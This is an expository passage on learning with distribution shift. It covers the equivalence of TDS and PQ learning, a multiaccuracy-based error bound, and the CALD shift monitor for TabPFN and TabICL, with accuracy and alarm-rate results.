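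*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reports that learning of this kind is efficient for any class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials, even when no rule is perfect. For half-spaces and a normally distributed source in $d$ dimensions, the running time grows roughly as $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$. This is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$, so the result matters for theory, but with $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it comes to about $10^{130}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is far too many to run in practice.

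The test also rejects harmless shifts. A classifier that is perfect by day and by night would work for the yard camera on any schedule. But the new schedule changes the average brightness, so a moment test would reject the target data.

### The two kinds of refusal are equivalent

Klivans and colleagues prove that, if the source may have any distribution, an efficient method for rejecting a whole sample (a TDS learner) can be turned into an efficient method for deciding which inputs to refuse (a PQ learner), even though the first task looks much easier. The converse was already known.

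If the TDS learner accepts, the selector accepts every input. If the learner rejects, it has distinguished source samples from target samples. Suppose each sample contains 1,000 inputs, and the learner accepts 95% of source samples and 5% of target samples. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 90 points in total, or 0.09 points per replacement on average. The learner's decision therefore contains a little information about whether a single input came from the source or the target, which gives a very weak domain classifier.

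The proof combines many such classifiers to divide the inputs into three kinds of region. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, its classifier labels the inputs. The selector refuses regions whose inputs come almost entirely from the target, which excludes few source inputs. Regions whose inputs come almost entirely from the source can get any label, since few target inputs fall there. The errors on accepted inputs total at most $2\varepsilon$ of the target distribution. DANN trains its features to defeat a domain classifier, whereas this proof uses domain classifiers to mark the inputs on which the learner should not answer.

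The equivalence also implies that, with no assumption about the source distribution, TDS learning of half-spaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), for which no efficient algorithm is known despite decades of work. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target. This gives an efficient PQ learner for half-spaces that works for any source and target.

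### Multiaccuracy

When no rule is perfect, the usual bound on the target error adds the source error, a discrepancy and the joint optimal error $\lambda^*$. Stavropoulos removes the source error from this sum by changing what the learner minimizes. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier $h$ is

$$\text{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\Big(\Pr_T[h(x)\ne f(x)]-\varepsilon_S(f)\Big).$$

It is small when $h$ disagrees with each candidate $f$ on the target no more often than $f$ errs on the source. The learner can estimate it without target labels. If $h^*$ is the classifier with the smallest sum of source and target error, then

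$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\Pr_T[h\ne h^*]+\varepsilon_T(h^*)\le\text{SMAE}(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)=\text{SMAE}(h)+\lambda^*.$$

Suppose there is no shift and the best classifier misclassifies 10% of inputs. The usual bound on its error is 10% + 20% = 30%, while the new bound is about 20%. The new bound still depends on $\lambda^*$, so it does not protect against reversed labels.

Stavropoulos leaves the source distribution as it is, because reweighting it to reduce the discrepancy can raise $\lambda^*$ by any amount. Using multiaccuracy as the standard for TDS learning makes the problem at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For half-spaces and a normally distributed source, the paper proves that a broad family of algorithms needs time growing at least as fast as $d^{c/\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c>0$.

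### Detecting harmful shift in tabular models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical monitor for TabPFN and TabICL that can raise an alarm but offers no such guarantees. These tabular foundation models train on millions of synthetic datasets and then classify new rows of a table from labelled examples in their input, with no further training.

Their method, CALD, builds on the same idea as the critic in the disagreement discrepancy. It needs a small set of labelled source examples, called anchors, and works as follows:

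1. Take a batch of source inputs and record the model's predictions on it.
2. Briefly fine-tune the model's last layers to classify the anchors correctly and to contradict those predictions.
3. Record the final loss on the anchors, reset the model and repeat with other source batches.
4. Do the same with each new batch in use, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is lower than in 95% of the source runs.

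If the new batch resembles the anchors, the model has to label some inputs correctly and similar ones incorrectly, which keeps the anchor loss high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the feature space, these demands hardly conflict and the loss falls.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts with batches of 128 inputs, and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. The table shows how often, in per cent, CALD and a test based on MMD raised an alarm on eight of these shifts. A good monitor has low values in the first four rows and high values in the last four.

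| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | MMD | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −9.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Census income | 3.1 | 100 | 2 | 58 |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| CelebA | 4.5 | 46 | 73 | 3 |
| Tissue slides | 8.9 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 100 | 46 | 99 |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 100 | 71 | 71 |
| Forest cover | 83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

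MMD detected every harmful shift in the table but also raised an alarm on nearly every harmless one, because it responds to any change in the inputs. CALD was more selective, but its results depended heavily on the model, and it almost always raised a false alarm on the bank data. The comparison somewhat favours CALD because its learning rate was chosen using data known to be shifted, although a fixed learning rate gave similar average results.

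With 50 calibration runs and settings fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most about 7% when there is no shift. Detection has no comparable guarantee at realistic strengths of shift, because the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They also explain that a monitor of this kind cannot avoid false alarms on harmless shifts, because accuracy drops only to the extent that more inputs fall where the model errs, while the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere. The method does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.
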